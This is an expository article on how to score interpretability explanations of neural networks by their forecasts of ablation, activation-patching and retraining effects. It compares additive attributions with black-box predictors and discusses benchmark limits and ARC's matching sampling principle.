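# Black-box predictors on intervention-prediction benchmarks: how to score explanations of neural networks so that curve fitting does not win

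## What an intervention-prediction benchmark measures

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The steps use numbers called weights, which training sets automatically. A person can read every weight and still not know why the network labels one photograph "keyboard" and another "ballpoint pen". Interpretability researchers try to explain such behaviour and need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

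An intervention-prediction benchmark tests an explanation of a neural network by using it to forecast the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network or its training data. Evaluators make the change, measure the output, and score the explanation by how closely its forecast matches the measurement. Anything that takes a description of an intervention and returns a forecast is a predictor, including a large trained network whose own workings nobody can read. Such a black-box predictor may forecast very well and explain nothing, so people who build benchmarks or judge their scores need to know which rules make accurate forecasts a sign of understanding.

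### Ablation, patching and retraining

Ablation switches off one or more components of a network. A component is any part that the researcher treats as a unit, such as a convolution filter in an image classifier, which responds to a small visual pattern, or an attention head in a language model, which carries information from one word position to another. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablate a component by setting its weights to zero. They count 22,720 components in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, where each component is a filter, and 82,944 in a vision transformer, where each is a row of a weight matrix. Some researchers instead replace a component's output with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled, because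 zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. To find where a language model stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, a researcher following Heimersheim and Nanda's recipe runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting a few chosen values with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those values carry information about the landmark. Patching preserves information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence is in English, whereas ablating the same values would remove that information too.

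Retraining interventions change the data a network is trained on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, drew random subsets of a training set, trained a new network on each and recorded its output on a chosen image. They trained 300,000 networks on half-sized subsets of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. The results describe the training procedure rather than any single network, because random starting weights and data order lead to different networks even when the subset is the same. Ablation and patching don't have this noise because, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a fixed input and a fixed intervention completely determine the output.

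An ablated network differs from the network that would have existed without the component. Shah and colleagues note that zeroing weights moves activations away from their usual range, and the predictor has to forecast the effect of that change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports similar shifts under several common patching methods and constructs small examples in which the shifted activations trigger pathways that ordinary inputs never use. An accurate forecast of an altered network's behavior can therefore be misleading about the original network.

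### Why researchers grade explanations by their forecasts

Many explanations are attributions, which score how much each component or training example contributes to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the methods for components, training data and input features share most of their techniques. The methods often give conflicting scores, so we need a way to evaluate them.

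Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reviewed ways to evaluate scores that attribute a network's predictions to its training examples. Inspecting the top-scoring examples by eye is subjective, and two images that look alike may not influence the network alike. Checking the scores against an agreed true value, such as the effect of leaving out each example singly, takes too much computation on large networks. Results on a side task, such as finding mislabelled images, depend heavily on the task chosen. Park and colleagues proposed that a useful attribution should let its user predict the effect of training on a different subset. Shah and colleagues argue similarly that someone who understands how a network's components shape a prediction should be able to estimate how the prediction changes when some of them are removed.

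Philosophers of science have a related reason for asking about interventions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), mechanistic explanations are valuable partly because they identify the parts responsible for a phenomenon, which makes clear how to change it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a barometer, which forecasts the weather without producing it, so moving the needle by hand does not change whether it rains. An explanation of a neural network can likewise predict the network's ordinary behaviour without identifying its causes, and questions about interventions expose this. Many attributions could fail such questions, because most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

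However, a predictor that has learned what usually follows an intervention from thousands of past examples will also pass the test, even though it contains no mechanism.

### Turning an attribution into a predictor

Take a network with $N$ components and one input $z$. Describe an ablation by a list $m$, with $m_i = 1$ if component $i$ remains and $m_i = 0$ if the researcher has switched it off. A component model is a function from such lists to estimates of the network's output on $z$. In Shah and colleagues' experiments the output is the margin, meaning the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. The linear component model is

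$$g^{(z)}(m) = b^{(z)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^{(z)} m_i ,$$

where $w_i^{(z)}$ is the attribution score of component $i$ and $b^{(z)}$ is a constant. To forecast an ablation, add up the scores of the parts that remain. With three components scoring 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.5, the forecast for the intact network is 3.0. Without the first component it is 1.0, and without the first and third it is 1.5.

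Any method can supply the scores. Shah and colleagues ablate random sets of 5% or 10% of the components, between 50,000 and 200,000 times depending on the network, and fit the scores by linear regression. A method that needs less compute ablates each component alone and uses the resulting change as its score. The choice matters because some components can take over from others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from the circuit a language model uses to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit includes three primary attention heads and eight backups that take over when a primary head fails. Summing the effects of ablating each of these eleven heads alone predicts a change of 0.67 when all eleven are ablated, but the measured change was 1.30. The single ablations had small effects because a backup was still there. For a random set of the same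 size, the sum roughly matched the measured change.

Predictions about retraining use the same formula, with training examples in place of components. Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted function a linear datamodel. Its inputs record which examples are present, but not their contents. Park and colleagues extended this method to attributions not designed as predictors, by summing the scores of the examples in the subset and using the sum as the prediction.

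### The held-out correlation score

To score a predictor, the evaluator draws new interventions that played no part in fitting it. These give measured outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and forecasts $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$. For ablations Shah and colleagues report the Pearson correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)(\hat y_j - \bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\hat y_j - \bar{\hat y})^2}} ,$$

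where a bar marks an average, and then average $\rho$ over many inputs. It equals 1 when the forecasts rise in a straight line with the outcomes and 0 when there is no linear relation.

For retraining, the usual measure is the linear datamodeling score of Park and colleagues. It computes the Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, over random training subsets of a fixed size, then averages over test examples. This takes roughly 100 to 500 retrained networks. The score was still the standard in November 2026, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026). For components, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also uses rank correlation, to compare component scores in a language model with the damage from 156 knockouts.

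A correlation stays the same when every forecast is doubled, so it cannot show whether the forecasts have the right size. It is also undefined when all the forecasts are equal, which can happen even when the attributions are correct. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where training succeeds only with at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has an exact Shapley value of 1/4 (the average difference a group makes when the groups join one at a time in random order). Adding these values gives every pair of groups a forecast of 1/2, although only four of the six pairs succeed.

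Training noise also limits the score, so two retraining scores are comparable only when their noise levels are similar. Let $\lambda$ be the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and suppose the evaluator averages $R$ retrainings per subset. Vary and colleagues show that a predictor whose true Pearson correlation is $\rho$ will score about $\rho/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, they estimate a median $\lambda$ of 3.43, so with the customary five retrainings, a perfect prediction of the average outcome scores about 0.77. For a language model on a question-answering dataset, $\lambda$ is 0.19 and the maximum score is about 0.98.

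### The three parts of a task

These scores belong to a larger family. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-scanning study that "found" responses to human emotion in a dead fish, treats every explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and defines an interpretability task by three choices. The query distribution $\mu$ is the rule for drawing questions, here interventions. The admissible class $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of predictors that may count as explanations. The error measure $D$ gives the distance between a forecast and the true answer. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer from explanation $e$, the risk of $e$ is its expected error over questions:

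$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right].$$

The best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk, though several may tie. If even the lowest risk is high, no explanation of the permitted form fits the network.

Several common scores turn out to be special cases:

| Score | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
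| Probe accuracy | What property does the current input have? | Linear maps from internal values to the property | Classification error |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output after ablating everything outside the candidate circuit? | Subnetworks | Divergence between output distributions |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | What is the output after swapping matching internal values? | Ways of matching a proposed algorithm to the network's internal values | 0 for agreement, 1 for disagreement |

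Component attribution also fits this description. Its questions are random ablations of a fixed size, and its admissible class is the linear functions. Its score, the correlation $\rho$ between outcomes and forecasts, is closely related to an average of errors on single questions, though it is not one itself. If outcomes and forecasts are rescaled to mean zero and variance one, the mean squared error is exactly $2(1-\rho)$.

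The meaning of a score depends on $\mu$. In Asiaee's example, a test swaps each internal variable with probability $p$. The disturbances are mild at $p = 0.1$ and severe at $p = 0.5$, so fidelity figures with different $p$ measure different things. The direction of a patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only when both A and B supply the right values. Copying A's correct value into a run that has gone wrong improves nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying a wrong value for A into a good run breaks the behaviour. A benchmark built on the first kind of patch would give a perfect score to an account in which A has no effect.

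*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no choice of the three parts is correct for every purpose, and that researchers could choose them to favour an explanation they already prefer. It requires researchers to declare their choice. This makes a score interpretable, but a bad entry can still win.

### The network as its own perfect predictor

The risk formula depends only on the forecasts and the true answers, not on how a predictor makes its forecasts. The network itself can therefore be entered as a predictor. For a question about losing components 3, 17 and 40, this entry switches them off, runs the input and reports the output, which is the true answer by construction. Its risk is zero under every query distribution and every error measure that gives zero for a correct answer, so fresh or harder test interventions can't raise it. In a retraining benchmark, the equivalent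 entry trains new networks on the given subset and reports their average output. With enough runs, it reaches the best score that noise allows.

Shah and colleagues note that one could explain how a network's components combine into an output by pointing to the network's own computation, but they call this answer "correct but not satisfying" and ask for a simple, interpretable function instead. Yet their formal definition of a component model allows any function from lists of ablated components to numbers. A table with a row for each of the $2^N$ possible ablations would qualify, as would a second neural network larger than the first. They impose simplicity only by restricting themselves to linear functions. Ilyas and colleagues also allow any map in theory and choose a linear one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes the datamodel as a simpler function that does not involve training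 a new model, which excludes rerunning the training but still allows a huge network fitted to past results. These definitions rely on simplicity to distinguish explaining a network from imitating it, but none specifies how simple a function must be.

As a working definition, an account of a network gives understanding to the extent that a person or a procedure can use it to answer new questions without rerunning or refitting anything large. This is looser than the definition in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, where interpretability is the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The looser definition includes procedures because people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, according to studies that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites. Nobody can hold 22,720 scores in mind, but a short program can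 sort and compare them. Shah and colleagues used a simple statistical test on their scores to choose components whose loss would make ResNet-50 forget one class of image. Ablating eight of them cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with little change in overall accuracy. The regression had been used only to predict the effects of random ablations, so which components to ablate was a new question.

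The notion includes the computation needed to use an account but not the computation needed to produce it, which can be very large. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the influence of every training example on one test prediction by differentiating backwards through the whole training run. A user can then add the scores of any few examples to forecast how removing them would change that prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that these forecasts are nearly perfect but that each further test prediction needs another pass through the run. Shah and colleagues' component scores also have to be recomputed for each image.

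## Entering a black-box predictor and measuring how well it does

The people who run a benchmark can easily ban entries that rerun the network, but banning models trained on records of past interventions is harder, because many attribution methods learn from the same kind of records. They should therefore enter such a model themselves. Its score shows how accurate a predictor can be without any account of how the network works.

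### Building the rival

The recipe has four steps:

1. Draw interventions at random from the query distribution. For ablations, each one is a list $m$ of ones and zeros.
2. Carry out each intervention and record the network's output.
3. Train a flexible model to forecast the output from the description of the intervention, keeping back some records to choose settings such as the model's size.
4. Freeze the model, draw new interventions and score its forecasts.

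Shah and colleagues' method, COAR (component attribution via regression), follows the same steps except the third. COAR fits one score per component, while a black-box predictor may use a neural network or boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A fair comparison gives both the same records. Heidari and colleagues do this for retraining. They fit every predictor to the same training subsets and outcomes, and choose its settings on separate validation subsets.

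The test interventions must be new to the predictor. With 22,720 components, a random draw will practically never repeat an earlier one. But eight groups of training data have only 256 possible subsets, so the evaluator has to exclude those already used. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, carried out the test ablations only after freezing the predictors, so no test outcome could influence the fitting.

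How many records a builder can collect depends on the intervention. An ablation record takes one run of the network, so a builder can collect hundreds of thousands. A retraining record takes a whole training run. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model 96 times for one experiment, and so few runs give a flexible learner little to learn from.

### A toy network with 30 components

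A small example shows what the black-box predictor can achieve. A network has 30 components, including A, B, C and D. On a particular input, it outputs 1 if at least one of A and B is intact and at least one of C and D is intact, and 0 otherwise. The other 26 components have no effect. Each test ablation switches off each component independently with probability one half.

Write $a, b, c, d$ for the states of the four components that matter, with 1 for intact and 0 for ablated. The output is

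$$f = \big[1-(1-a)(1-b)\big]\,\big[1-(1-c)(1-d)\big].$$

Each bracket equals 1 with probability 3/4, so the output is 1 with probability 9/16, and its variance is $\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac{7}{16} = \tfrac{63}{256}$.

Because the components fail independently, the best additive score for each is the average difference it makes. When A is intact, the first bracket is certainly 1. When A is off, the bracket is 1 only if B is intact, which has probability 1/2. The second bracket is 1 with probability 3/4 in both cases, so the score of A is $(1-\tfrac12)\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac38$. By symmetry B, C and D have the same score, and the other 26 components score zero. The best additive attribution is therefore

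$$g = -\tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac38\,(a+b+c+d).$$

Each of the four states has variance 1/4 and contributes $(\tfrac38)^2\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{9}{256}$ to the variance of the forecast. These contributions sum to $\tfrac{36}{256}$, which is 4/7 of the true output's variance of $\tfrac{63}{256}$. The forecast's correlation with the true output is therefore $\sqrt{4/7} \approx 0.76$.

The additive attribution errs mainly when exactly two of the four components are intact. It forecasts 9/16 for every such pair, although two of the six pairs fail, as in Heidari and colleagues' example with four groups of training data, and more data cannot fix this. A method that ablates one component at a time does even worse, because ablating any one component leaves the output at 1, so all 30 components score zero and the forecast never changes.

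The logical formula explains all of the variance, but a flexible learner can come very close. Adding products of two components to a regression lets it explain up to 58/63 of the variance (92%). Adding products of three raises this to 62/63 (98%), and adding products of four makes the fit exact. Because the outcomes contain no noise, 50,000 random ablations are enough to determine all 31,931 coefficients of that last regression. This is the smallest number of ablations that Shah and colleagues used in any of their setups, and about 0.005% of the roughly one billion possible.

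A person could still read that regression, since only nine of its coefficients would differ from zero. A large neural network trained on the same 50,000 ablations should be almost as accurate, but with the rule spread over thousands of weights. If the network gets one ablation in a thousand wrong, equally often in each direction, its correlation with the true output is 0.998. If it gets only one in ten thousand wrong, it will get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 ablations about nine times out of ten.

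Accuracy therefore distinguishes the additive attribution from the other two entries, but not the formula from the neural network. Yet a reader can easily see from the formula that losing both A and B causes failure and losing both A and C does not. The formula is also far shorter, which matters if a benchmark penalizes length in bits.

The toy rule is easy to learn because its interactions are hierarchical, meaning that every smaller group within A, B, C and D also carries some of the signal. A learner can therefore start from single components and build up. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that boosted trees beat random forests, neural networks and a linear fit on a simulated function of this kind. The trees did poorly on a function made only of five-feature interactions, with no signal in smaller groups. A benchmark should enter more than one black-box predictor,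 because a different learner may do well where the first scores badly.

### Predicting ablations

COAR (2024) has the best-documented scores for forecasting ablations of real networks. Shah and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18, a small CIFAR-10 image classifier with 2,306 filters, using 50,000 random ablations. On new ablations of the same size, the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.74 with the measured margins. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used 100,000 ablations and the correlation was 0.65. The best competing method, which scores each component by ablating it alone, reached 0.34 on the same network. COAR also beat its competitors on a vision transformer, using 200,000 ablations.

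Squaring these correlations suggests that COAR's scores explain roughly 55% of the variance for ResNet-18 and 42% for ResNet-50. Repeating an ablation gives the same output, so the rest is not measurement noise. Part of it must come from interactions between components, which a flexible learner could pick up. Another part may come from a shortage of data, since COAR had about 22 ablations per coefficient for ResNet-18 but only about four for ResNet-50. This shortage would also limit a flexible learner, which has more to estimate.

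Some later attribution methods have higher correlations, but on easier questions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* calculates how strongly each part of a language model acts on the layers after it. It tests these scores by removing one component's contribution from the input of later layers and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Within a layer, the scores' correlation with this damage is 0.72 to 0.96, for models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These figures are not an improvement on COAR's 0.65, because the test ranks single components by their average effect over many texts, whereas COAR predicts the effect on a single image of removing more than a thousand ResNet-50 filters at once.

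Butler and colleagues trained boosted trees, a flexible predictor, on ablations of a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers at a time (96 attention heads), switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They also fitted a linear model to these records and used each predictor to choose which heads to keep. On 111 further questions, the model kept more of its accuracy when the trees were used to choose the heads, which suggests that the trees had learned useful interactions between heads. However, they report only the accuracy of the pruned models, not how well either predictor forecast new random ablations. They do report forecasts for a related task, hiding words or image patches from a model, where the trees were about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear fit.

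Their method also converts the fitted trees into an explicit list of interactions. On a text task and an image task, about 200 terms kept almost all of the accuracy. A black-box predictor can therefore sometimes lead to an account that people can read.

Tomaszewski compared a learned predictor with an additive rule on an artificial network with 24 components, some of which back each other up. The learned predictor used boosted trees and was trained on all 24 single ablations, 56 ablations of pairs and eight substitutions of one component for another. The additive rule predicted the effect of ablating a pair by adding the effects of the two single ablations. On unseen pairs the additive rule was much more accurate, with an average error of 0.004 against 0.027, because most pairs did not interact. On a small set of pairs chosen because they do interact, the learned predictor was more accurate,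 with an error of 0.028 against 0.054.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. A version of the learned predictor trained only on single ablations had an error of 0.021 on the interacting pairs, lower than the version trained with pairs, so the advantage over the additive rule cannot have come from observing how pairs behave. In a separate experiment, though, increasing the number of observed pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the error on unseen pairs from 0.034 to 0.015 and raised the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.88.

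Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, criticise COAR and similar methods for assuming that effects are additive. Their small neural networks, trained to imitate classifiers of particle-collision data, typically explained 85% to nearly 100% of the variance on new test cases. But they made small changes to the classifiers' inputs rather than their components, and did not test an additive predictor for comparison.

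There seems to be no published comparison of COAR and a strong learned predictor on the same unseen ablations of a large real network. The data for this comparison would be easy to obtain, since COAR's ablation records could train both.

### Predicting activation patching

Language models can also learn to predict the effects of interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict the results of activation patching on a target model, Qwen3-8B. In a typical question, the target is given "Paris is the capital of", but some of its internal values are replaced with values from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The predictor must predict whether this changes the target's answer and, if so, to what.

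For each question, Li and colleagues chose one word position and one quarter of the target's layers. They averaged the replacement values over those layers and put the average into all of them. The predictor received the sentence, the position, the layers and the replacement values, which Li and colleagues inserted into its input as if they were a word. They balanced the questions so that the answer changed about half the time, so a predictor that always answered "unchanged" would gain little.

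| Predictor of Qwen3-8B | Whole answer correct | Content of the output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 18.8% |

Most of the predictive ability came from training on records. Qwen3-8B could barely do the task before fine-tuning, and a different model learned to answer more than half of the questions exactly. The ten-percentage-point advantage for self-prediction supports what Li and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than other models can.

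Privileged access may give a model an advantage without any special insight, because a copy of the target already uses the same internal code and so can interpret the inserted values more easily. Another experiment by Li and colleagues points to this explanation. They trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and scored the descriptions by their similarity to reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, but its close relative Llama-3-8B did just as well, with 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues trained a layer to translate the target's internal values into those of the larger model.

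A copy of the target also contains the computation that the question is about. This probably matters more in a third experiment, which involved no internal values. Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer. The fine-tuned copy gave the full correct response 83.4% of the time, against 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of Qwen3-8B will tend to choose the same answers as the original, with or without the hint, so it can make its prediction partly by rerunning the network, which a different model cannot do.

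Li and colleagues did not compare their predictors with an additive attribution. Such an attribution could predict whether the answer changes, but not what the new answer is, unless it had a score for every possible word. A fair comparison would therefore test only predictions of whether the answer changes. Without one, we know that a trained black box can reach 64% on patching, but not whether it does better than an explanation people can read.

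### Predicting retraining

Butler and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the 300,000 retraining records that Ilyas and colleagues had used to build linear datamodels in 2022. They used the trees to find groups of training images that interact, such as near-duplicates that add little to one another. They do not report whether the trees forecast new retrainings better than the linear datamodels. Even 300,000 records may be too few for that, because they provide less than a fifth as much data per input as the smallest amount used in their word-hiding tests.

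Other methods avoid retraining by using gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would alter the output. Two of these, TRAK and MAGIC, also make additive forecasts.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, compared several of these methods with a flexible predictor. Theirs is a kernel method, which forecasts the result for a new subset $s$ from its similarity to subsets $s_1, \dots, s_n$ seen before:

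$$\hat F(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i\, e^{-\gamma\, d(s,\,s_i)},$$

where $d$ counts the items on which two subsets differ, $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades, and fitting determines the weights $\theta_i$. The weights belong to past subsets, so no training item has a score of its own. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues estimated the outcomes used for fitting from gradients, and retrained models only for the test.

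Heidari and colleagues use either sums of products or chains of small matrices, which can represent interactions among many groups with few parameters. These predictors are easier to interpret than a black box but harder than a readable formula. The table compares the linear predictor with the best flexible one in each experiment.

| Study | Task | Score | Linear | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
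| Heidari and colleagues | Chains of arithmetic steps, 24 groups of data | Normalised squared error (lower is better) | 0.669 | 0.071 |
| Heidari and colleagues | Fine-tuning a language model on facts, 10 groups | Share of variance explained | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Addition with remainders | Rank correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A quadratic formula with remainders | Rank correlation | 0.44 | 0.52 |
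| Zhang and colleagues | Ten robot-manipulation tasks | Rank correlation | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The flexible predictor leads in every row, though some leads are uncertain. For example, the 0.30 for addition had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. On the three tasks of Zhang and colleagues, TRAK scored 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Noise from retraining lowers all of these correlations, but entries tested on the same retrained networks have the same maximum possible correlation, so their ranking is still informative.

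The gap between the linear and flexible predictors is largest on a task built to resemble the toy network. Several groups of training data teach the same arithmetic step, and a model needs at least one group for each step it performs. When Heidari and colleagues doubled the number of observed subsets from 512 to 1,024, the linear predictor's error fell only from 0.687 to 0.669, while the best flexible predictor's error fell from 0.148 to 0.071. Flexible predictors can also do worse than the linear one when few subsets have been observed. In a test that varied the examples in a language model's prompt, with only 32 observed subsets, one flexible predictor had an error of 2.02, compared with 1.14 for the linear predictor.

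The way a benchmark collects forecasts can hide the flexible predictor's lead over the linear one. On a task with eight groups of data, Heidari and colleagues scored each fitted predictor on its own forecasts and on sums of the Shapley values calculated from it. The kernel method's own forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes, but its Shapley sums reached only 0.39. The linear predictor scored 0.34 both ways. A benchmark that accepts only one score per training item would therefore make the two predictors look nearly equal.

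A neural network can also produce attribution scores. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) presents AirRep, a trained encoder that attributes a language model's behaviour to its training examples. The scores are easy to read, but nobody can interpret the network that computes them. In tests with 100 retrained models per dataset, AirRep had a higher linear datamodeling score on all four datasets than every other method compared, including gradient-based ones.

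Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Heidari and colleagues include MAGIC, one of the strongest attributions, in their experiments. Ilyas and Engstrom define a predictive attribution as an explicit function from the choice of training data to the model's output, so a kernel method would also qualify. When only a few training examples are removed, MAGIC's predictions are already nearly perfect, so a black box can improve on them very little. A black box is more likely to win when many interchangeable examples are removed, because the effect of removing them together is no longer the sum of their individual effects.

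## Limiting what the predictor may see and compute

Some of the black-box predictors above learned from thousands of recorded interventions, and one was a copy of the network it had to predict. A benchmark can remove these advantages by limiting whether a predictor can see the network's weights, whether it can run the network, how many recorded interventions it can be fitted to, or how much computing time it gets at test.

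### Four resources to ration

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the weights | Copying the network | Training an imitation on recorded outcomes |
| No running of the network at test | Reading off the true answer | Stored answers and imitations trained beforehand |
| Few recorded interventions | Interpolating from masses of data | Making more records with the help of the weights |
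| Little computing time at test | Rerunning or retraining the network | Stored answers and small, fast imitations |

Withholding the weights also excludes any explanation that someone worked out by reading them. But an entrant who has the weights can rebuild the network, so a ban on running it does little without a limit on computing time. One run gives the exact outcome of one ablation on one input, so the limit per question must be shorter than the time one run takes. This would exclude the fine-tuned language models of Li and colleagues, which were about as large as the network they predicted, but not a small network trained on ablation records.

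Limiting the number of records mainly hurts flexible learners. For the toy network with 30 components, a regression with products of up to four components has 31,931 coefficients, while an additive fit has 31. With 1,000 recorded ablations, ordinary regression can determine the coefficients of the additive fit but not those of the larger model. The additive attribution may then win only because it needs less data.

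Entrants who have the weights can also make their own records before the test. Capping the computation they use to prepare might not prevent this. Recording 50,000 ablations of an image classifier on one photograph takes 50,000 runs, which is less computation than one training pass through CIFAR-10.

An entrant could easily memorise the answers when there are few possible questions, such as one for each of the 256 subsets of eight groups of training data. A table of the toy network's outputs for every possible ablation would take up only 134 megabytes, but no table could be large enough for a network with 22,720 components. A limit on file size therefore rules out complete tables for all but the smallest networks. Drawing the test questions after entrants submit stops them from storing only the answers they need.

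### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains the most fully worked-out combination of such limits. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would behave catastrophically, even when this is too rare to show up in tests. Its proposal concerns a network's average output over many inputs rather than its output on a single input.

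Such an average is usually estimated by running the network on $N$ random inputs and averaging the outputs. If the outputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/N$. ARC conjectures that an algorithm that computes its estimate from the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same computing time.

To state this precisely, write $M_\theta(c, x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$. Here $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that stays the same while $x$ varies. In an ablation benchmark, $c$ could be the list of ablated components, and the question would be how the network behaves on average without them. The matching sampling principle then makes these claims:

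1. For every network architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, which is a fixed algorithm.
2. For every choice of weights $\theta$ there is some advice $\pi$ about the network's structure, whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$.
3. Given $\theta$, $\pi$, $c$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator takes at most about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
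4. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than the error from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

5. The estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

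The context prevents memorising. ARC's first version had no context, so the advice could contain the average and the estimator could output it. With a random context, the same advice must work for every $c$, and it is too short to list all the answers.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. In ARC's example, a network's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who has worked out that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities by sampling would take about three million runs in total, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about $10^{18}$.

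In other cases structure helps only a little. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, only the first ten matter, and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations follow no pattern. With time for 512 runs, even an estimator that varies only those ten bits can check only half the combinations, and its error is not much smaller than the error from sampling. This is why ARC conjectures only that estimators can match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

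The principle implies that good advice exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and produces the advice in roughly the time training takes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why tracking the training may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights can hide their structure in the same way, studying them after training may be hopeless.

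### Deducing from structure and generalising from examples

Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as the estimate of a network's average output. An estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, because it treats the 100 inputs as representative. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$. It should count the 100 observed outputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, because the observed outputs alone give no reason to change it. If the network always outputs 1, the estimator can reach that answer only by using advice that explains why.

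*A Mike's-Eye View* turns this into a rule that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen. The rule covers a network's parts as well as its output, so the estimator must not assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples. It may still choose at random which cases to examine.

A black-box predictor trained on ablation records breaks this rule, because its forecasts rely on new ablations following the patterns in those records. COAR, the regression method of Shah and colleagues, breaks it too. The logical formula for the toy network would follow the rule if someone derived it from the weights, but not if someone guessed it from the records. Its forecasts are the same in both cases, so test scores cannot show whether an entry follows the rule.

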